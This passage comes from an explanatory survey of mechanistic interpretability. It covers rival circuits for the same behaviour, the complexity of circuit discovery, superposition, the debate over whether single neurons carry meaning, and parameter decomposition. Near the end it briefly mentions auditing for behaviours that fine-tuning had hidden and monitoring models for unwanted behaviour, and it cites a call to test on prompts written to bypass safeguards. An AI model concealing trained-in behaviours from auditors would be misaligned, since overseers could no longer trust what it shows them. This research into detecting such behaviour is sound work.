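Even when the parameters are fixed, there may be more than one answer to which parts of a network produce a behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives about the smallest example. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either part alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so looking for the smallest circuit gives a tie. Intervening on one part at a time rules out both of these circuits. When the input is 1, setting A to 0 leaves the full network's output correct but makes the output of a circuit with only A wrong, and the same goes for B. Only the circuit with both parts responds to these interventions as the network does.

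"Smallest" can also mean several things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. Part 1 computes x₂, parts 2 and 3 each compute x₁, parts 4 and 5 each compute whether the inputs differ, and part 6 always gives 0. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of parts equal 1, so its output always equals x₂. Of the 64 possible subsets of parts, 16 give x₂ on every input.

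| Grade of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Part 1 |

Five circuits are subset-minimal, and they support different explanations. Part 1 reads x₂ directly, while parts 2 and 4 compute it from x₁ and whether the two inputs differ. Common search methods remove parts one at a time and keep each removal that does little harm, so they guarantee only the weaker grades of minimality.

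The behaviour of a trained network can also have more than one explanation. Yavuz (2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*) credits Méloux and colleagues with showing this in 2025 for networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations of what its parts computed. Searching the network for a proposed algorithm did not identify a unique explanation either, because the same algorithm can fit in several places.

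Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that do the Mary-and-John task. They searched for a set of connections that does the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, and both were right every time. Across twenty such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

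Those 11 connections weaken the claim that the circuits are really different, because on their own they get more than 90 per cent of the sentences right. Three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, get 86.7 per cent right. When Chen and colleagues removed those three from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent, close to guessing. New searches that could not use the three found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 per cent. Counting shared connections therefore understates how much the circuits depend on the same connections for their accuracy.

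Chen and colleagues reply that good circuits without the three connections exist if one splits the task by the order of the names. But once the order is fixed, the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by picking that position without working out who gave the drink. Their ablations of the intact model are more persuasive evidence that no single connection is indispensable. Removing any one of the three leaves accuracy above 99 per cent, while removing any two lowers it to about 31 per cent.

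### Do rival circuits compute the same thing?

Two circuits with different parts might still carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task in which a model sees A B C D and later A B C, and must continue with D. They grouped words into frequency bands, from common to rare, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found with one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

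The tests could have missed real differences, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The same methods found two separate mechanisms in these models. They also found that a common way of scoring circuits is flawed because it keeps all the outgoing connections of a circuit's parts, including ones the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

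Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached the opposite result on GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. Mahale varied seven of the analyst's choices, such as the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections, and the circuits agreed in function barely more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale then turned each circuit into a standard statement of the sort a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common in late layers.

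Both results can be right, because Makou and colleagues kept their method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. Mahale's collection probably also includes many poor circuits. Nearly every candidate passed under one measure of success, which produced about half of the surviving circuits, while most candidates tested under the other three failed. The disagreement is therefore partly between good and bad explanations. It is still a practical problem, because every setting came from published work and analysts have no agreed way to tell which circuits to discard. Fixing the measure of success reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but 59 per cent of pairs still gave different statements.

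Yavuz tested groups of 12 neurons, few enough to try all 4,096 subsets. Asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, small language models answer "Scar". When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 chosen neurons with their activations on the question of who the main character is, the answer became "Simba". Replacing four of the neurons was enough in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. Among all the questions whose answer changed, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This happened mostly when the model was unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the data.

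An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that such groups can be easy to misinterpret. Zeroing 12 neurons in a model choosing between capital cities cut its margin for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model depended on the neurons' steady signal, and there was no sign that they carried information about particular capitals.

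### Comparing interpretations without stating them

If one algorithm can appear as many circuits, it may be easier to test whether two models use the same algorithm than to identify it. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose such a test in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

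To apply the test, they make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check, for each model, whether its activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. If the models share an algorithm, each check should come out like a coin toss. If they do not, a model should nearly always be closer to its own variant. With s as the average number of "own variant" results in each pair of checks,

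congruity = 1 − |s − 1|

so models that cannot be told apart score 1 and completely separate ones score 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they had written. The six algorithms, each with 100 variants, decided whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sorted the numbers and two counted them. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the Mary-and-John task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

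With this method, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a large one, as Sun and Toneva suggest doing with Pythia models of 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. But the method needs a circuit at the start to determine which parts it may alter, and Mahale's results show how much that circuit can depend on the analyst. Models that share an algorithm may also respond differently to damage. On this same task, small Pythia models largely repair themselves, but the largest one does not.

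### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

An analyst who has defined the best circuit may still be unable to find it. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that finding the smallest set of neurons that reproduces a network's output is NP-hard, even for one input. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in time that grows only as a power of the network's size.

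The proof turns the clique problem, which is known to be hard, into a problem about neural networks. The clique problem is to find k people in a group who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a neural network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. This network has a working circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when k such people exist. For k = 3, the circuit has eight neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also solve the clique problem quickly.

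In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), the same researchers extended the analysis to many other questions about multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks built from layers like those in the first section. These are the results for a single input or a known list of inputs:

| What the analyst wants | Exact answer | Approximate answer |
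|---|---|---|
| The smallest circuit that works alone | Intractable | Intractable |
| The fewest neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable | Intractable |
| The fewest neurons to patch to get a chosen output | Intractable | Intractable |
| The fewest neurons that together touch every working circuit | Intractable | Intractable |
| A working circuit of any size, with one neuron it cannot lose | Tractable | Not needed |
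| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another | Tractable | Not needed |

Finding a small circuit that works on all possible inputs is in an even harder complexity class. Limiting the search to shallow networks does not help. Counting the working circuits would show how common alternatives are, but this is also intractable. Checking whether a network still works without any few neurons from a chosen set is feasible when the set is small.

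The proofs rule out five kinds of approximation guarantee. The first two are that an algorithm always finds a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within any percentage the user chooses. The other three allow an algorithm to be wrong on a small number of cases, to be right only with high probability, or to be always right but only usually fast. The proofs don't rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit never more than ten times the smallest size.

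These worst-case results mean that any fast method must fail on some networks. The proofs use networks constructed to encode clique problems rather than trained networks. Gradient descent may produce networks whose circuits are much easier to find, just as software often solves large practical cases of problems that are NP-hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues point out that analysts could translate several of the paper's single-input problems into a form that such software accepts.

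They accept that trained networks might be easier, but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often give unfaithful circuits or contradict one another. That evidence is ambiguous, because methods would also contradict one another if a network had many good circuits and each method found a different one. Having many good circuits would make it easier to find one. Chen and colleagues found their three-connection circuit with a tiny search, by pruning to 11 connections and then checking every smaller set. However, the circuit reproduces the behaviour only 86.7 per cent of the time, and the theorems concern exact agreement. It is still an open question how hard typical trained networks are.

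### Whether a short description must exist

Complexity theory studies how hard it is to find a small circuit. Lillicrap and Kording, whose argument appears in the first section, are more pessimistic. They suggest that a capable network may have no short description to find, because the detail it stores about the world does not compress. They add that the rules for playing Go are "heavy tailed", meaning that the rules left out of any short list still matter a lot. As evidence, they cite researchers' difficulty in shrinking photo-recognition networks below about 100,000 parameters.

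The Mary-and-John circuits have such a tail even though the task is very narrow. A circuit with three connections gets 86.7 per cent of the sentences right, one with eleven gets over 90 per cent, and circuits that get nearly all of them right use about 900. Even the three-connection circuit is not a short description, because it passes through an MLP with 4.7 million weights, and a diagram of the connections can leave out most of the computation, which happens inside its parts.

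But the number of weights is a poor measure of how long a network's description must be. Because of symmetries and flat directions, many different lists of weights describe the same function, so a good description could leave out much of what distinguishes them. The figure of 100,000 was also only what the compression methods of the time had achieved, and no proof shows that better methods couldn't improve on it. Some researchers now make a short description an explicit goal when they split a network's weights into pieces.

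The argument is also weaker when the aim is to understand how a network uses its knowledge. A telephone directory can't be compressed, but one sentence can explain how to look up a number in it. Similarly, if a network stores facts about balloons and clowns in the same way, a short account of how it stores and retrieves them could be correct without listing them. Predicting the network's answers about balloons would still require the relevant facts. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether networks store facts this uniformly.

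Lillicrap and Kording think a network's architecture, loss and learning rule are compact enough to understand. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) build on a similar hope in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They want a theory that predicts overall quantities, such as a network's error, and ignores most of the detail, as the physics of gases does. Lillicrap and Kording had objected to the gas comparison because atoms are interchangeable, whereas each neuron may be unique. Reordering symmetry does not resolve this objection, because it makes the neurons' places interchangeable but not their weights. The objection matters less for predicting average error, which follows simple empirical laws in many cases. It matters much more for explaining why a network gave one particular answer, because a theory of averages leaves out the details that determine that answer.

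## Whether single neurons carry meaning

Any short description of a network needs units, and the neuron is the obvious first choice. Each neuron produces one number, which we can record for any text, and the nonlinear function acts on neurons one at a time, so blending two of them would generally change what the network computes. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect meaningful neurons by proving that if activations cannot be negative and activity uses energy, the best code gives each neuron one variable underlying the data. Many newer language models allow negative activations, so the theorem does not settle whether those models have meaningful neurons.

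### Three features in two dimensions

Many researchers came to doubt that they do because of superposition, the hypothesis that features outnumber neurons and overlap. In 2022 a group at Anthropic worked the idea out with small ReLU networks and artificial data. A minimal case has three features and only two numbers to store them in. Each feature gets a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

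a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap of two directions is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For a and b this is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two pairs also give −0.5. The network stores an input by adding up the directions of the features that are present. It reads a feature back by taking the overlap of that sum with the feature's direction and applying ReLU.

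| Features present | Stored numbers | Overlaps with a, b, c | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5 that each feature adds to the others' readings is called interference. ReLU removes it completely when only one feature is present. When two are present, each is read at half strength, and when all three are present, all three readings are zero.

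Whether superposition reduces the average error depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two are present with probability 3p²(1 − p), giving a total squared error of 0.5, and all three are present with probability p³, giving an error of 3. The average error is therefore 1.5p²(1 + p). A network that stored two features perfectly and ignored the third would have an average error of p. If features are present 1 per cent of the time, the average error is 0.00015 with superposition and 0.01 without it, a difference of about 66 times. If they are present half the time, the error is 0.56 with superposition and 0.5 without it, so ignoring one feature is better.

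A space of d dimensions has only d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, has 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in it typically overlap by 1/√4096, or 1/64. If k other features are present, their combined interference is about √(k/4096) times the signal, which is a tenth of the signal for 41 features and as large as the signal for 4,096. Even in a space this large, storing features in nearly perpendicular directions works only if most features are absent most of the time.

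### The neuron for cats and cars

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known case, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron responds to more than one feature, and superposition is one possible explanation. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons could have the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the features do not outnumber the neurons. A neuron may also look polysemantic because the inputs that activate it share something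 the researcher has not noticed.

It matters which explanation is right, because under superposition the network could have packed its features in many almost equally good ways, so knowing one thing that a neuron responds to barely helps predict what else it responds to. Early attempts to label neurons seemed to confirm this. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, only 5,203 explanations captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. Many researchers gave up on interpreting single neurons and trained a second network to separate the first network's features. The usual choice was a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as the sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A transcoder is similar but learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input.

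### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the discoverers of the cat and car neuron, argued that he and most of the field had misread the early examples. He made the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the new reading is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron has one meaning, a shape, and it seemed to have two because people labelled it with objects.

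*Zoom In* had also shown a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons, from which later layers could recover it. That would be superposition in the strict sense. But Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses the combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit with a similar structure.

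The essay proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step was small, but the result might look like a random mixture to anyone who saw only the finished neuron.

When a network has too few neurons for its features, superposition predicts that unrelated features will share a neuron, whereas Cammarata expects neurons to cover coarser categories. He retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the retrained network 99 to 100 per cent were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy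 to interpret. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the small versions, whereas the large versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

This is the best evidence in the essay, because it changes the number of neurons and checks what happens to their meanings. It also fits an older result that counts against single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image model even older than InceptionV1, the main directions of variation in the activations explained the network more fully than its most important neurons did, and people found them clearer. One would expect this if old architectures made neurons messy. But the claim that the retrained networks are legible rests largely on one researcher's judgement, and images of objects may be an unusually easy case.

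For language models the essay offers estimates. A neuron in most current ones multiplies two weighted sums, a gate g and a value u. Its activation is close to g × u when g is well above zero, and close to zero when g is well below. With g = 3, for example, the activation is about 5.7 if u is 2 and −5.7 if u is −2. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, so the two signs, which Cammarata calls poles, push the model in opposite directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat the poles as separate detectors, and a line of algebra shows why:

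g × u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

A strong positive activation requires a large u + g, and a strong negative one requires a large difference between u and g. These two conditions correspond to nearly perpendicular patterns in the input. A neuron whose positive and negative activations respond to unrelated patterns would therefore look polysemantic to anyone who had not separated the two.

In preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He warns that the figures are imprecise because they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines.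 Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it looked only at earlier words.

Work from outside Goodfire supports part of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits traced directly through neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 published transcoders with the MLPs they imitate and found that many learned features duplicated single MLP neurons. These features accounted for more than half of all feature activations in late layers of several models. They also reappeared when training started from a different random seed, while the other features tended to vary.

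But in the same experiments, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features only at their strongest activations. When Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled from the whole range, neurons were noticeably harder to interpret, and their activations fell into several separate clusters. In early layers, few transcoder features matched a neuron. Neurons were also poor at detecting specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the intended phrase for 75.6 per cent of phrases, while neurons in a dense model did so for almost none.

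### Testing neurons in a language model

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which splits its MLPs into many small networks called experts and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. They tested three ways in which neurons could be the wrong units.

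To test whether neurons matter only as parts of broad patterns of weak activity, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which are also the easiest to describe. This is a reason to ignore the weak activations, although the average loss can hide failures on rare inputs.

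Neurons might also do too many different things for a short description to cover. Tigges and colleagues went beyond the texts that activate a neuron and traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped its activations by these connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare extra mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are still polysemantic by this test.

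The last question was whether the descriptions were specific enough to predict anything. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and described it in ordinary language. Using only the description, a separate judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a loose description of a Colorado neuron would separate articles about Denver from almost anything else. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from the description, token by token. This reversed 73 per cent of the ablation damage that such a replacement could reverse. The judge could also use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard if the description only fitted existing examples.

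### What the critics dispute

Many of the published objections to the essay came before these results. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that, even if true, would not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

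The companion paper answers Potts's complaint about evidence for at least one model. It does not answer Hilton, whose figure measures something different from Cammarata's 90 per cent, so both can be correct. Someone could have a good label for nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how the model wrote a particular paragraph. Cammarata acknowledged that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

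A measurement from late November makes the gap clearer. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the 2.9 per cent rise in loss as a fixed allowance and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

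| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed to keep the loss low falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold, to 286,000 per token. Whether this counts against Cammarata depends on the purpose of the analysis. It doesn't affect whether each neuron has a clear label, but clear labels would barely help someone follow a calculation from start to finish through that many neurons. A particular behaviour can depend on far fewer, because keeping the loss low requires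 preserving everything the model does.

inneratom-ai also questions the figure for Goodfire's model. The test had left out a shared expert that is active on every token. With its neurons included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8, although 12 per cent are enough if one ranks them all together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. A simple clustering method that sorted the same tokens made neurons look almost as selective. Whether this happens in Goodfire's model is unknown, since inneratom-ai has not run the check there, and its router depends less on what the token is.

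The choice of texts matters too. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked for tests on gibberish, on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts written to bypass its safeguards. These requests are fair, because a main reason for inspecting a network is to anticipate what it will do on inputs unlike those already tried, and a label that holds for ordinary web text might fail on such inputs.

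### Superposition between the layers

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream between layers but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs compression more. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 per dimension, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Attempts to split a network's weights into working pieces have so far found fewer active pieces in MLPs than there are neurons, which is also a reason to doubt superposition there.

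One well-known counterexample has also weakened. A toy model seemed to compute 100 separate ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, which would be superposition in the neurons themselves. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the apparent gain to a noisy connection that mixed the model's inputs and so changed the task. The gain grew with the amount of mixing and vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

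Language models may know more facts than they have neurons, but this doesn't necessarily require superposition, because a fact doesn't need its own neuron. A hundred neurons contain 161,700 different groups of three, so a small number of neurons can distinguish many facts if each fact uses several. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for building an MLP that stores facts without training. To store F facts, the MLP needs a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is the best possible rate.

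Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons in trained models add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Those inputs have little in common, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact.

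Some of this dispute is about definitions. If every fact counts as a feature, then facts that share neurons are in superposition by the usual definition. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that the shared neurons mostly do have meanings of their own, which is the part of the dispute that matters for interpretability.

### Models trained with few active neurons

Another approach is to train the network so that its neurons have to specialise. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer language models on short children's stories. Each layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, but on every token it keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. (The sparse models in the first section had most of their *weights* at zero instead.)

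A language model scored each neuron by describing the texts that activated it most, then using only that description to sort 20 new examples into active and inactive ones. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 in a dense model of the same width. Korznikov and colleagues also traced single predictions through very few neurons. After a prompt in which hungry Jack goes looking for something, 11 neurons were enough to give the word "eat" 95 per cent of its normal probability. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach this level.

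The cost is width. The dense model that predicted equally well had only 1,024 neurons per layer. Across 35 models the loss followed

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256 and K is the number active at once. Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore takes about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse neurons. Superposition predicts this mixing when many features have to fit into fewer neurons, and it counts against the view that a crowded network simply forms coarser categories. However, the dense layer had to reproduce a calculation designed for far more neurons, and a network that learns the task itself could find a different one. The low scores of the ordinary dense models are harder to dismiss,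 although these models are tiny and the test includes weak activations, which Tigges and colleagues largely set aside.

### Labels and connections

Even if every neuron had a correct label, one would still need to know how the network combines the neurons to tell what it computes. In the exclusive-or network from the first section, when the inputs are zeros and ones, the first neuron counts the ones and the second is active only when both inputs are 1. These labels are complete and correct, but the function also depends on the output weights. The network computes exclusive-or with output weights of 1 and −2, "or" with 1 and −1, and "and" with 0 and 1.

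In a transformer these connections are much harder to interpret. Each neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, and the strength of its direct connection to a later neuron is the overlap between that vector and the later neuron's input weights. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. Because so many vectors share 4,096 dimensions, most pairs will overlap slightly whether or not the model uses the connection. This superposition between layers would make the connections hard to interpret even if every neuron had a single clear meaning.

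Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tried to find groups of neurons that work together without deciding in advance what to look for. On ten million prompts they scored each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B by

|h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top next word. This estimates how much the neuron matters to the prediction. They linked neurons that scored high on the same prompts unusually often, and split the resulting graph into communities. Then they ablated each community on new prompts, and separately ablated the other neurons in the same layers.

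One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, favours words that begin with a vowel after "an". Without it, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Shilov and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities do not change. Removing all six neurons gave a median of 4.99, but removing any one of them did almost no damage, because they mostly push the prediction in the same direction. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave 0.053. The ten were these six and four others that rank among the most important on more than 20 per cent of all prompts.

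Removing all the neurons in these layers except the four gave a median of 3.15, so it did less damage than removing only the six. The same thing happened with the Mary-and-John circuit, and a list of labels would not reveal such interactions.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of such communities, including one of eight neurons for addition and one of 42 for multiplication. Together, the communities account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and for twelve or more layers on 3.3 per cent. The other prompts may involve calculations spread over many more neurons, or the search may have missed their communities. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) also builds its features from neurons that are active together, and these steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than features from sparse autoencoders did. Related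 features shared some of the same neuron combinations.

Even the effects of well-understood directions can combine in unexpected ways. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two vectors that each steered a model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third. A single vector could also produce four different tasks at four different strengths. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the joint effect of two labelled directions follows from their labels. Because Hewitt set out to find such vectors, the results do not show that a model's own neurons often combine this way.

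Labels can be useful without explaining any of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards such uses. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team's main long-term aim had been to decompose networks into interpretable components, but that it now gives more weight to monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

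## Splitting a network's parameters into working parts

How neurons combine depends on the weights between them, so labels for the neurons alone don't describe it. Parameter decomposition splits each matrix (a table of weights) into a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them to process any one input. A piece can span multiple neurons and attention heads, so the method does not assume that the network learned to compute with the units its designers laid out.

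The most developed version is adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). It builds on two methods from 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition used a lot of memory because every piece was as large as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition used smaller pieces and tested them by removing random combinations, but researchers applied it mainly to toy models.

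### A two-by-two example

The pieces have rank one, which makes them about as simple as a matrix can be. A rank-one piece computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, then multiplies a fixed vector by that sum and adds the result to the output. If v holds the input weights and u is the fixed vector, the whole matrix is

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), which turns the inputs x₁ and x₂ into 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. Here are two ways to split it:

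| Split | Piece | Sum it computes | Vector it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By column | P | x₁ | (3, 1) |
| By column | Q | x₂ | (1, 3) |
| By sum and difference | R | x₁ + x₂ | (2, 2) |
| By sum and difference | S | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) |

The column pieces P and Q add up to W, and so do R and S. If the network only feeds this matrix multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), R and S are the better choice. R alone gives the right output for (1, 1), which is (4, 4), and S alone gives the right output for (1, −1), which is (2, −2), whereas each of these inputs would need both P and Q. For multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), P and Q are better. The best split therefore depends on the inputs as well as the matrix. It also depends on later layers, because if they ignored the difference between the two numbers in each output, no input would need S.

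The method allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so that it can separate features in superposition. But extra pieces also allow spurious solutions that use fewer pieces per input. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With P and Q, the input (1, 1) needs both pieces. Adding R and −R leaves the total equal to W, but now P alone can handle (1, 0), Q alone (0, 1) and R alone (1, 1), so each input needs only one piece.

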